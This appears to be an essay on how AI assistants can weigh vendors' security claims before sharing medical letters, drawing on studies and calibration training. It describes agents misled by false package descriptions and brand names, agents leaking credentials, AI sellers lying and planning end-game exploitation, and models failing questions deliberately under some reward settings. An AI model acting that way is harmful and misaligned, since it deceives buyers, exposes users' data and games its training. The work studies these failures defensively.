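The experiment closest to a security claim comes from Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*. They asked a coding agent to add one of two software packages to a project. One package's description falsely stated that the other was no longer under active development, which matters for security because abandoned software eventually stops receiving fixes. The description contained no instruction to the agent, and the package's publisher had posted it under its own name in the usual way.

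The agent chose the package with the false description in all 72 pairs, even though the package registry's data supported choosing the accurately described one. In one pair, the accurately described package had 69 times as many weekly downloads, and its latest release was fourteen months newer.

Other models varied enormously. Across eight model versions, the false claim worked anywhere from never to always. On a further panel of 13 agents, it worked in 50.7% of decisions. Some models are clearly able to resist it, but a developer can't assume that a new model will. (The experiment ended when the agent called the installation tool, so nobody installed anything.)

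The researchers then added a valid digital signature. The agent still chose the wrong package in 69 of 72 pairs, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. But the signature proved only who had published the package. An assistant could make the same mistake by treating a valid remote attestation report as support for every other claim on the vendor's page, including "SOC 2 certified".

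Names can also influence agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how agents that coordinate other agents respond to the identity each one displays. It reports that, on average, the coordinating agent acted on a risky answer in 72.0% of cases even when another agent contradicted it. Confirming the identities made the risky label more credible, and hiding them was the most consistent defence. An assistant could similarly remove a vendor's name and badges from its technical documents before a model evaluates them, and look up the company's history separately.

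Louck and colleagues also tried labelling each description as a statement by its publisher. The agent repeated the label but still reasoned from the false claim, and again chose the wrong package in all 72 pairs. The strongest labelling they devised reduced the attack's success to 4.2%, but it disturbed honest choices more than deleting the false sentence did.

One solution is to ask whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim, which is called having standing. For example, a publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a competitor's package has been discontinued. Software can often decide this from the registry's ownership records without checking whether the claim is true. On the panel of 13 agents, removing sentences that failed this test cut the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%.

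An assistant could use the rule to ignore one translation service's claims about another's security. But the rule doesn't help with most security claims, because services make them about themselves, and a service has standing to describe itself even when it is lying.

### Lies that contain no instruction

Most defences for AI agents look for prompt injection. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that attackers often don't need a hidden command. If an agent is looking for a cheap flight, a filter might catch a website's command to ignore all competitors. But the website could instead falsely promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter for commands would miss this because the promise isn't a command, and an agent working as its developer intended might still buy the ticket.

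An AI agent can't reliably detect a false claim from its wording, because a liar can copy the style of an honest page. The agent also can't refuse to be persuaded by anything it reads, since it would then have no reason to search. Schlichtkrull concludes that the agent needs to do what human fact-checkers do. It should pick out the claims that matter, look for independent evidence, investigate who is making the claims, reach a judgement, and explain it to the user.

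Schlichtkrull wrote 60 test scenarios with the help of a language model, covering charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each, a model decided whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. The 19 models tested included about 88% of the documents on average. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest, at 61.7%, and almost every model included the documents about fake charities.

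The models did much better with help. A sentence refuting the document reduced the average to about 39%, a critical report on its source to about 15%, and both together to about 5%. Larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones from the same company.

Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and source reports, so the experiment shows how models use a good fact-check but not whether they can produce one. The best automated systems at the time judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. The scenarios were also fictional, and a model might include a document in a summary without treating it as true.

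The argument applies fully to security claims. Kohler misled people about its toilet camera without using a hidden command. A claim like that would be hard to verify with ordinary fact-checking, because news articles may only repeat the company's announcement, as they did for Kohler. An assistant therefore needs technical evidence as well as more articles.

The source reports worked better than the refutations, which is encouraging because an assistant usually can't refute a claim that data is "never stored", but it can look up a company's age and its record with regulators.

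### Markets that make lying expensive

A marketplace can try to make sellers more honest instead of making buyers more sceptical. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), using a simulation called TruthMarketTwin in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Before a purchase, buyers could see the seller's ratings, the advertised quality, the price, and whether the seller had staked money on the claim. They learned the true quality only afterwards. A seller earned $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by selling a bad one as good, in which case the buyer lost $4.

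When ratings were the only check on sellers, about 46 of 357 sales per run were of misdescribed goods. When the researchers asked about their plans, all the sellers said they intended to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. In another version, sellers could stake $8 on a listing, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the description. A seller whose lie was caught then lost $2 overall. Misdescribed sales fell to about 14 of 462, and the buyers' total benefit nearly doubled.

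The study used one older model and only five runs of each version, and the results varied a lot between runs. The stakes also did little to reduce cheating when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way. Still, the direction of the effect makes sense, and the sellers' plans for the final round have a real equivalent, since a translation service about to close has little reason to protect its reputation.

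Stakes work in this simulation because buyers eventually find out what they bought. A stake on a promise that data is "never stored" would, like the threat of a lawsuit, deter only a service that thought someone could prove it had stored the data.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a marketplace that can't check its sellers' claims. AI sellers competed by writing product listings, and invented features at rates of 63% to 80% even when told to be honest. As buyers, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a padded listing over an honest one for the same product at least 95% of the time. As in *Toolflation*, the buyers couldn't tell which features were real, so their preference for the longer list was understandable.

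The marketplace in this study sees only complaints, and some of those are mistaken. A simple penalty for every complaint would punish honest sellers too. The researchers instead reduce a seller's reputation by this amount:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × r) × (D − 0.075)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. If D is below 0.075, there is no penalty. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so an honest seller stays under the threshold. If 25% of a dishonest seller's buyers complain, the penalty applies to the 17.5 percentage points above the threshold. For the same excess, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with the worst, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each complaint probably reflects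 more deception.

Under this rule, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. After a seller's rating fell, the researchers also showed it a short reminder to reconsider what it had been doing. With the penalty and a version of the reminder that stayed in the seller's memory, invention fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model.

However, the method has a serious gap when applied to privacy claims. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when deceived buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. A user whose translator secretly keeps the letters will notice nothing and has no reason to complain, so the dishonest service would face no penalty. Ordinary customer reviews have the same problem. An assistant can learn a good deal from them about the quality of the translations, but almost nothing about what happens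 to the letters afterwards.

### Data handed over without any claim

Agents also give away private data to recipients that have made no promise to protect it. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests at Okta, a company that sells login and access-control software. They set up a mock website for a pie business, with an enquiry form that asked for an email address and other routine details. An agent with access to stored login details was given the single task of filling in the form. It entered an email address, passwords, keys for online services and a GitHub access token, all in the email field.

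That agent used a small model that lacks the usual safety restrictions, so a mainstream assistant would be much less likely to do this. Another test in the same series is more relevant to checking a service's security. An agent that needed access to an X account asked the user to type the login details into a Telegram chat, which was not end-to-end encrypted. In a third test, an agent posted a secret access token in Telegram and then immediately warned that this was unsafe and that the user should cancel the token. Kirk and Daly report single cases without failure rates, and Okta sells protection against such failures.

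*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports data leakage rates from tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes tested three unnamed large models on 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming new employees and booking flights. Nobody attacked the agents. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also mentioned that the agent's employer was considering suing the other company, information the agent was supposed to share only with its own colleagues.

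Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model. The agents completed between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs without making mistakes or mishandling data, depending on the model, the group of tasks and the institute. Some agents mishandled data even when they completed the task. In Singapore's runs of a task about a delayed laptop order, two of the models met all the customer service requirements in every run but also broke at least one data-handling rule each time.

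In all 60 runs that Singapore did of its own six tasks, the remaining model followed every data-handling rule, so such failures aren't inevitable. The exact rates are less certain, because a language model graded the results and the two countries' figures differed. On those six tasks, the same model made no mistakes of any kind in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 35.0% in South Korea's.

The agents in these privacy tests mostly had to work out which details each recipient needed, and didn't have to judge whether a recipient's security claims were true. Even after finding a trustworthy translation service, an assistant could still share too much by uploading the user's entire medical folder when the user wanted only 40 pages translated.

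## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to share

Even with a SOC 2 report, a valid remote attestation report and a rebuild that matches the published source code, an assistant can't be certain whether the translation service's operator can read the letters. It has to estimate from the evidence how likely that is, and then decide whether the likelihood is low enough to share these letters.

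### The rule for updating

The assistant starts with a prior, the probability it gives a claim before looking at the evidence. Suppose its prior that the operator can't read the text is 0.30, which is low because most translation services work on readable text on ordinary servers. The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

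posterior odds = prior odds × the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence

The posterior odds are the odds after the assistant has taken the evidence into account. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose 60% of the operators who can't read their customers' text have a SOC 2 report, as do 50% of those who can. The ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. It is close to 1 because a company can follow its own controls while its staff read customers' text.

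Multiplying 0.43 by 1.2 gives odds of 0.51. To get back to a probability, the assistant divides the odds by the odds plus one, which gives 0.34.

Now suppose that 60% of the operators who can't read the text can show a valid remote attestation tied to reproducible source code, and that 4% of the operators who can read it can too. Some of that 4% have tampered with the hardware, and others read the scans on an ordinary server before the text reaches the enclave. The likelihood ratio is 60/4, or 15, so a valid attestation raises the odds that the operator can't read the text to 7.7 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

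### Counting one source twice

The rule works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, which means that once the assistant knows whether the claim is true, one piece doesn't help it predict another. A SOC 2 badge, a "trust page" listing the company's controls and the SOC 2 report itself are far from independent if they all come from one auditor's work. An assistant that gave each of them a ratio of 1.2 would reach a probability of 0.43, when it should have counted them as one piece of evidence and reached 0.34.

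To avoid this, the assistant should ask how much the badge adds once it already has the report. Nearly every company with a report displays the badge, whether or not its staff can read the data, so the badge's likelihood ratio is about 1 and it doesn't change the probability. In practice, the assistant can look for a single lie or mistake that would invalidate several pieces of evidence at once. If the auditor never did the work, for example, the badge, the page and the report are all worthless, so they count as one piece of evidence.

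Evidence can also be worth more in combination. A measurement and published source code are each worth little without the other, so the assistant should apply the ratio of 15 to the pair rather than give each its own ratio and multiply the two.

### The decision about the medical letters

Whether 0.89 is high enough depends on what the user could gain or lose. Suppose the translation is worth 40 to the user, in dollars or any other unit. If the operator can read the full letters, the user loses 500 on average, after allowing for the good chance that nobody at the company ever looks. The assistant could also send letters redacted to remove names, dates and the hospital. The user would lose 50 if those were exposed, but the translation would be worth only 30, because the translator has less context and somebody has to put the details back.

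expected value = value of the translation − (probability that the operator can read it × cost of exposure)

| Evidence | Probability that the operator can't read the text | Full letters | Redacted letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −310 | −5 |
| SOC 2 report | 0.34 | −290 | −3 |
| SOC 2 report and remote attestation with reproducible source | 0.89 | −17 | +24 |

Sending nothing is worth 0. The assistant should send the redacted letters if it has both pieces of evidence, and send nothing if it has only the report.

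Withholding the full letters makes sense even though the service is probably telling the truth, because an 11% chance of losing 500 is an average loss of 57, more than the translation is worth. Sending the full letters would be better than sending nothing only if the probability that the service is truthful were above 0.92, and better than sending the redacted letters only if it were above about 0.98.

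If the assistant mistakenly counted one auditor three times, it would use a probability of 0.43. The redacted letters would then come out at +1, and the assistant would send them because of the double-counting error.

Some of these answers depend heavily on the estimates used. If the letters mention a rare diagnosis, a colleague could recognise the patient even without a name. If exposure of the redacted letters would therefore cause harm of 300 instead of 50, their expected value falls from +24 to −4, and the assistant should send nothing. Lowering the ratio for remote attestation from 15 to 3 would still leave the expected value at +10, and the redacted letters would be worth sending. So checking the redaction is a better use of the assistant's time than refining its assessment of the hardware.

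The answer based on the report alone is fragile in another way, because raising the prior from 0.30 to 0.36 would make the redacted letters just worth sending. Nobody can distinguish between those two priors for a small translation company, so the assistant should treat −3 as too close to call and look for more evidence.

If the assistant then asks for remote attestation and the service has none, that is evidence that the operator can read the text. On the figures above, 40% of operators who can't read the text would give this answer, compared with 96% of those who can, a likelihood ratio of 0.42. The probability that the operator can't read the text falls from 0.34 to 0.18, and sharing the redacted letters has an expected value of −11.

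### Redact, do it locally, go elsewhere or ask

The assistant has to redact the document before uploading it. It can replace names with labels such as "Patient A" and restore the real ones in the finished translation. With scans, it has to delete the text itself, because a black box drawn over a line in a PDF often leaves the words underneath. It can then ask a separate session to identify the patient from the redacted copy. If the session succeeds, the cost estimate of 50 was too low.

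The assistant may not need the service, since most assistants run on language models that translate well. The assistant's developer can often read the letters already, in which case having the assistant translate them would add no new recipient. A smaller model on the user's own computer would keep the letters from everyone else. If its translation were worth 25 and exposed nothing, using it would be slightly better than sending redacted letters to the service. The user might still need an outside firm if, for example, an insurer requires a certified translation.

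In that case the assistant can run the same calculation for other firms. It should compare them on what it has been able to check, rather than search until it finds a privacy page that reads well, since that favours the firm with the best writing.

Asking the user makes most sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows. The harm figure of 500 is a guess about somebody's life. A person who has already written publicly about the illness might put the harms at 50 and 5, which would make the full letters the better choice, at +34 against +29. A person whose employer doesn't know about the illness might put them far higher.

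Asking users about everything doesn't work, though. In an earlier version of the rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) warned that requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. One alternative is to let users set their preferences in advance. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes custom rules that do this for the company's always-on agents, with a separate check before an agent acts. A user could require the agent to ask before sharing any medical document, but let it share data with a weather app without asking.

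### How to report the verdict

A bad report to the user would be:

> This service is end-to-end encrypted and SOC 2 certified, so your letters will be safe.

This repeats the vendor's words as though the assistant had confirmed them. An overcautious report is hardly better:

> I can't guarantee the security of outside services. Please read the privacy policy before continuing.

That is true of every service in the world, so it doesn't help anyone choose. A good report might be:

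> The company probably can't read your letters, but I think there's about a one in nine chance that it can. Its server proved that it is running the published program. I can't rule out tampering with the hardware, and the audit report doesn't help much with that. I suggest sending a copy without names, dates or the hospital. If that copy leaked, someone who knows you might still recognise the diagnosis. Shall I send it?

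The good version separates what the assistant checked from what it couldn't check, and it describes the risks of the option it recommends. It gives a rough probability, since "88.5%" would suggest that somebody had measured the inputs. It also puts the doubt in the message, where the user will see it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the models' reasoning often mentioned a conflict that their answers left out.

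### When evidence expires

The assistant should store each piece of evidence with a date and with the event that would make it out of date.

| Evidence | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|
| Remote attestation report | A new connection, or a break-in after the program started |
| Matching rebuild | The next release |
| Minimum firmware version | The next published attack |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Time, since the period it covers is already over |
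| The company's record and location | A sale, a bankruptcy or new terms of service |

The assistant can repeat a remote attestation in about a second, so it has no reason to rely on last month's. When it can't renew other evidence on demand, it should gradually lower its probability that the operator can't read customers' text. Suppose that each month 2% of the operators who couldn't read this text become able to, through a redesign or a new owner. A probability of 0.89 would then fall to about 0.7 in a year. A user's permission to share should expire when the evidence behind it does. Otherwise, it becomes an "always allow" permission like the one that sent a stranger to Matt Robb's door.

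### Re-examining a "quantum-safe" claim

New mathematical discoveries can also make evidence out of date. Suppose the translation service also advertises "quantum-safe" encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that secure connections have traditionally used to agree on a key, so cryptographers have designed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The US standards agency NIST has standardised several, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

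On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices that an internal Claude model had found. The main one is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems whose number of steps grows far more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem. Two days later, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anyone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that AI had broken quantum-safe encryption.

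Britain's cybersecurity agency says these were separate events. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the lattice results and found that they don't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, although it expects the attack to improve. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster.

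NIST is vouching for its own standards, so its confidence shouldn't count for much by itself. The behaviour of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, is better evidence. That same week, the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which it would hardly have done if it thought the replacements were broken. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are "doing fine" and calls the lattice result completely theoretical.

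Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government won't disclose which algorithms the other discoveries affect, which makes them harder to assess. Valsorda infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, an older, very widely used method, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett (2026) is more cautious in *What do we do with keys?*, and points out that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving another off its list doesn't mean that it is insecure. Both are drawing inferences from the same document, so an assistant shouldn't count them as two independent sources. The official statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

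The assistant should ask the translation service which algorithm it uses. If the answer is ML-KEM, the assistant can accept the claim for now and check it again when NIST or the panel publishes something new. If the service uses its own lattice scheme or won't name one, these assurances don't cover it. In either case, the claim is about protection from eavesdroppers. The service's operator still decrypts the letters, so "quantum-safe" doesn't raise the probability of 0.89.

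The news about elliptic curves could lower that probability, because Intel's chips sign their attestation reports with a 256-bit curve. If Valsorda is right, someone who knows the secret attack might forge a report. The assistant could allow for this by cutting the ratio for remote attestation from 15 to, say, 10. The probability then falls to 0.84 and the redacted letters are worth +22 instead of +24, so the decision doesn't change.

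Weighing a worry in this way is good protection against panic. Shostack (2026) recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, told people "do not ignore this" and then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. An assistant that had responded to his first message by refusing every connection that uses elliptic curves would have lost access to most of the web.

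The assistant still has a reason to prefer a service that already uses ML-KEM, because somebody can record an encrypted connection today and decrypt it years later, and medical letters stay sensitive for decades. Signatures forged in the future don't create the same risk, since a fake attestation report made in 2030 can't expose letters the assistant sent in 2026.

### What the developers' own rules tell their models

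The current version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older version and found the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions the model follows, fundamentally unchanged. In the October 2025 version, web pages, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information.

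The October 2025 version also counts a request to a website as a side effect, like spending money, if the request contains sensitive details about the user. The model should judge the trustworthiness of the tool and of whoever receives the data, and be wary of a destination that asks for more than the task needs. In one example, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a web page promises instant verification if the model puts the user's social security number into a link. The model should ignore the link and look for official guidance.

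The new version lists manipulation by third parties among its main kinds of risk and emphasizes not exposing private information more than before. It also moves the rules on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this change. It seems reasonable for data sharing, since the letters belong to the user, but it makes the assistant's warning more important.

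Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. It also tells Claude to judge how far to trust each source, and to trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to collect their users' data illegally. The document explains its reasons at length and mostly relies on judgement rather than fixed rules, whereas Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules.

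Both documents handle commands better than assertions. If a vendor's page contains an instruction to upload the file at once, the model should not follow it under either set of rules. But a claim such as "never stored" is already information, and the model still has to decide how much to believe it. The documents call for good judgement here but offer no method such as the updating rule.

A developer's written rules for its assistant are also weak evidence of how the model behaves, because they are claims about its own product, like any other vendor's. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

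### Objections to checking

The developer can do the rebuilds and read the audit reports in advance. Each transfer then needs a check of only about a second, which should be fast enough even for a translation. The assistant should also skip any check that couldn't change its decision. For example, it doesn't need to investigate a weather service before sending a postcode, because sending it is worth doing even if the operator is dishonest.

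The assistant can estimate what a check is worth for the letters. With only the SOC 2 report, it sends nothing and the user gains 0. On the figures above, there is a 23% chance that the service will produce a valid remote attestation, in which case sending the redacted letters is worth 24. The check is therefore worth about 5.6 to the user, which justifies spending one second on it but probably not a week of correspondence with an auditor.

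The charge of paternalism is more serious. The letters belong to the user, who may want them translated quickly and not care who reads them. Both developers have taken this concern into account. In its constitution, as quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic says it wants Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The passages of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz reproduces include a warning against a model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

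The reply is that an assistant can inform people without overruling them. It should state the risk once, offer the redacted version, and send the full letters if the user still wants that. Keeping quiet wouldn't respect the user's choice, because people can't weigh a risk they haven't heard about. The objection still has some force. Most people will accept the assistant's recommendation, so its guess of 500 will often decide the matter. Medical letters may also describe a relative's inherited disease, in which case the user is deciding for someone who hasn't been asked.

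A small vendor might not be able to afford an audit, since even Delve's discounted package cost $6,000. But a missing SOC 2 report should count only slightly against it, because having one has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. On the same figures, not having one has a ratio of 40/50, or 0.8, which lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.26. If the small vendor rents a machine with a TEE and publishes reproducible source code, the probability rises to 0.84, compared with 0.34 for a large competitor with only an audit report. Weighing evidence this way puts small vendors at less of a disadvantage than they face with a corporate purchasing department that rejects anyone without a badge.

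These checks still put some new and small firms at an unfair disadvantage. A new company has no track record and can't build one quickly, and a firm of three human translators can't rely on a secure enclave to protect documents its staff have to read. The assistant can start by giving such a firm harmless documents, but it shouldn't put a patient at risk to help a newcomer get established.

The last objection is that checking makes it less clear who is responsible. If the letters leak after the assistant approved the service, the vendor may argue that the user relied on the assistant, the developer may point to a disclaimer, and both may point out that the user pressed "yes". It is hard to predict how a court would divide the loss. But the assistant's check shouldn't excuse a vendor that made a false claim, because the claim is false whether or not anyone tried to check it.

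The assistant can keep a record of the vendor's exact claim, the checks it ran, the probability it gave and the user's answer, which would make the question easier to settle. That record should stay with the user, since it reveals that there were medical letters to translate. It may also lead a developer worried about lawsuits to prefer an assistant that never commits to a judgment and tells everyone to read the privacy policy, which protects the developer but leaves the user to guess.

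## Training and measuring calibrated trust

The plan for the medical letters depends on a probability of 0.89, and it fails if the assistant estimates such probabilities poorly. A developer can test these estimates by giving the assistant many security claims already known to be true or false and comparing its stated confidence with the correct answers. The developer can also use the resulting scores to train the assistant.

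Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of claims that are true. If an assistant gives a probability of 0.8 to fifty claims, about forty of them should be true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Researchers usually report it as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

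An assistant can be calibrated without discriminating between true and false claims. Suppose 60% of services' claims are true and the assistant gives every claim a 0.6 probability of being true. Its calibration is perfect, but, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out about constant guesses, its confidence doesn't help find the claims that are more likely to be true. With the figures for the letters, a redacted copy would be worth +10 every time, so the assistant would send one to every service, including the 40% whose claims are false.

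### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring probabilities in 1950, for weather forecasts. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. If 60% of claims are true, an assistant that always says 0.9 loses 0.01 on each true claim and 0.81 on each false one, while an assistant that always says 0.6 loses 0.16 and 0.36:

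always 0.9: 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33

always 0.6: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

A more discerning assistant scores better than both. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to half the claims and 0.3 to the other half, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second turn out to be true. Its average score is 0.15.

The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has probability p of being true and the assistant says q, the average score is:

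p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The assistant can't change the first part without finding more evidence. If its belief is right, the second part is zero only when it reports that belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting what you believe always gives the best average score. Many reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, an assistant that believed 0.6 would lose 0.48 on average by saying 0.6 and only 0.40 by saying 1, so training would teach it to report every mild belief as a certainty.

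Papers also report a calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. If an assistant is right 60% of the time, its error is 0.30 when its confidence is always 0.9 and zero when its confidence is always 0.6. This number shouldn't be read alone, because an assistant with the same confidence in every answer can have zero error without separating correct answers from wrong ones.

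### Putting confidence into the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For questions with known answers, developers commonly give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model knew. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models start out overconfident and that this kind of training makes the overconfidence worse.

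Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

The model earns the highest average reward by giving its most likely answer and an honest confidence, so it has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, with zero confidence, to avoid the penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the average reward is p², which rises with p. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward creates this incentive, and show that some other proper scoring rules do too, but not the common logarithmic one, whose penalties have no upper limit.

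Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
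|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Telling the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on similar questions just from 0.37 to 0.34, so prompting is a poor substitute for training.

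The error of 0.21 on other sets is the lowest in its column, but it is still large. An assistant that rated a translation service at 0.99 would send the full letters. If the true figure were 0.21 lower, at 0.78, the user would lose 70 on average.

The weight of the penalty matters too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models with a Brier penalty and no reward for being right. Accuracy fell almost to zero, because a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Doubling the penalty while keeping the reward for right answers caused a subtler problem. The average reward becomes negative on any question the model is less than 50% likely to get right, so the model can get a higher reward by failing those questions deliberately. On a version of HotpotQA, accuracy fell from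 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones.

The Brier score is enough by itself for judging security claims if the developer sets each claim's wording, because the assistant can't swap in an easier question. If the assistant rewrites vague claims during training and then estimates the probability that its own versions are true, it can make the question easier again. For example, it could turn "never stored" into a promise no service could keep and give it a probability of zero.

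A developer may not need reinforcement learning to train an assistant to judge a fixed sentence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the right label is known, the developer can train the model directly on the scoring rule and avoid the noise of trial and error. Reinforcement learning is still useful for teaching the assistant which checks to run, because each attempt reveals only what its own checks found.

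### Does calibration survive new subjects and tools?

Nobody has thousands of verified security claims to train on, so a developer might have to train a model's calibration on another subject, such as mathematics. The evidence that calibration carries over between subjects is discouraging. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had learned calibration on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model did well on other mathematics, but its calibration error on factual questions was 0.730. *CALIBER* (2026) reports better results on science and trivia after training on mathematics, though it treats a set of obscure factual questions as a harder case. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separate confidence model can carry over from mathematics to facts, while *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable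 improvement across subjects. A developer should assume that training on other subjects won't be enough until a test on security claims shows otherwise.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no labels. The model answers each new question several times, and training moves its stated confidence towards the share of attempts that agree. This reduced the error on factual questions from 0.730 to 0.290. The method would be dangerous for security claims because every attempt reads the same vendor's pages. If a well-written page leads the model to accept a false claim in nine of ten attempts, the method trains it to state 90% confidence in that claim.

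Training a model to use tools can raise or lower its confidence in wrong answers, depending on the tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident a small model was on questions it got wrong. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in wrong answers was 0.879 without tools and 0.948 after training with a search tool. On a set of mathematics problems, training with a tool that runs code lowered it from 0.971 to 0.890. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that broken code produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, which the model treats as having found the answer. By analogy, an assistant may become more confident in a service just by reading its trust page, whereas a failed signature check gives it a clear reason to stop.

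Xuan and colleagues then tried Damani and colleagues' reward on search agents. Calibration improved greatly, but one model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The proof that honest effort earns more reward still holds, but the gain is very small on hard questions. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.01 for trying and 0 for giving up. Xuan and colleagues changed the reward so that every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. With the simplest settings, the same attempt then averages 0.11. The model's accuracy recovered to 45.5%, with a calibration error of 0.303, compared with 0.528 before any calibration training.

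These tests cover single answers, but checking a service takes many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state at each step how likely it was to finish the whole task. In a simulated household described in text, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara also looked for simpler explanations of such results, and in one experiment a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success better than the agent's own confidence did. The trained agent was good at recognising tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

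If password managers usually can't read their customers' files and translation services usually can, an assistant could similarly score well by recognising the type of service and ignoring the evidence. So a test should also measure how well it ranks translation services against each other.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that even after calibration training, models tend to report the same few confidence values. For the letters, the best choice is the redacted copy at 0.95 confidence and the full set at 0.99. A model that outputs 0.95 whenever its confidence is high can't distinguish these two cases.

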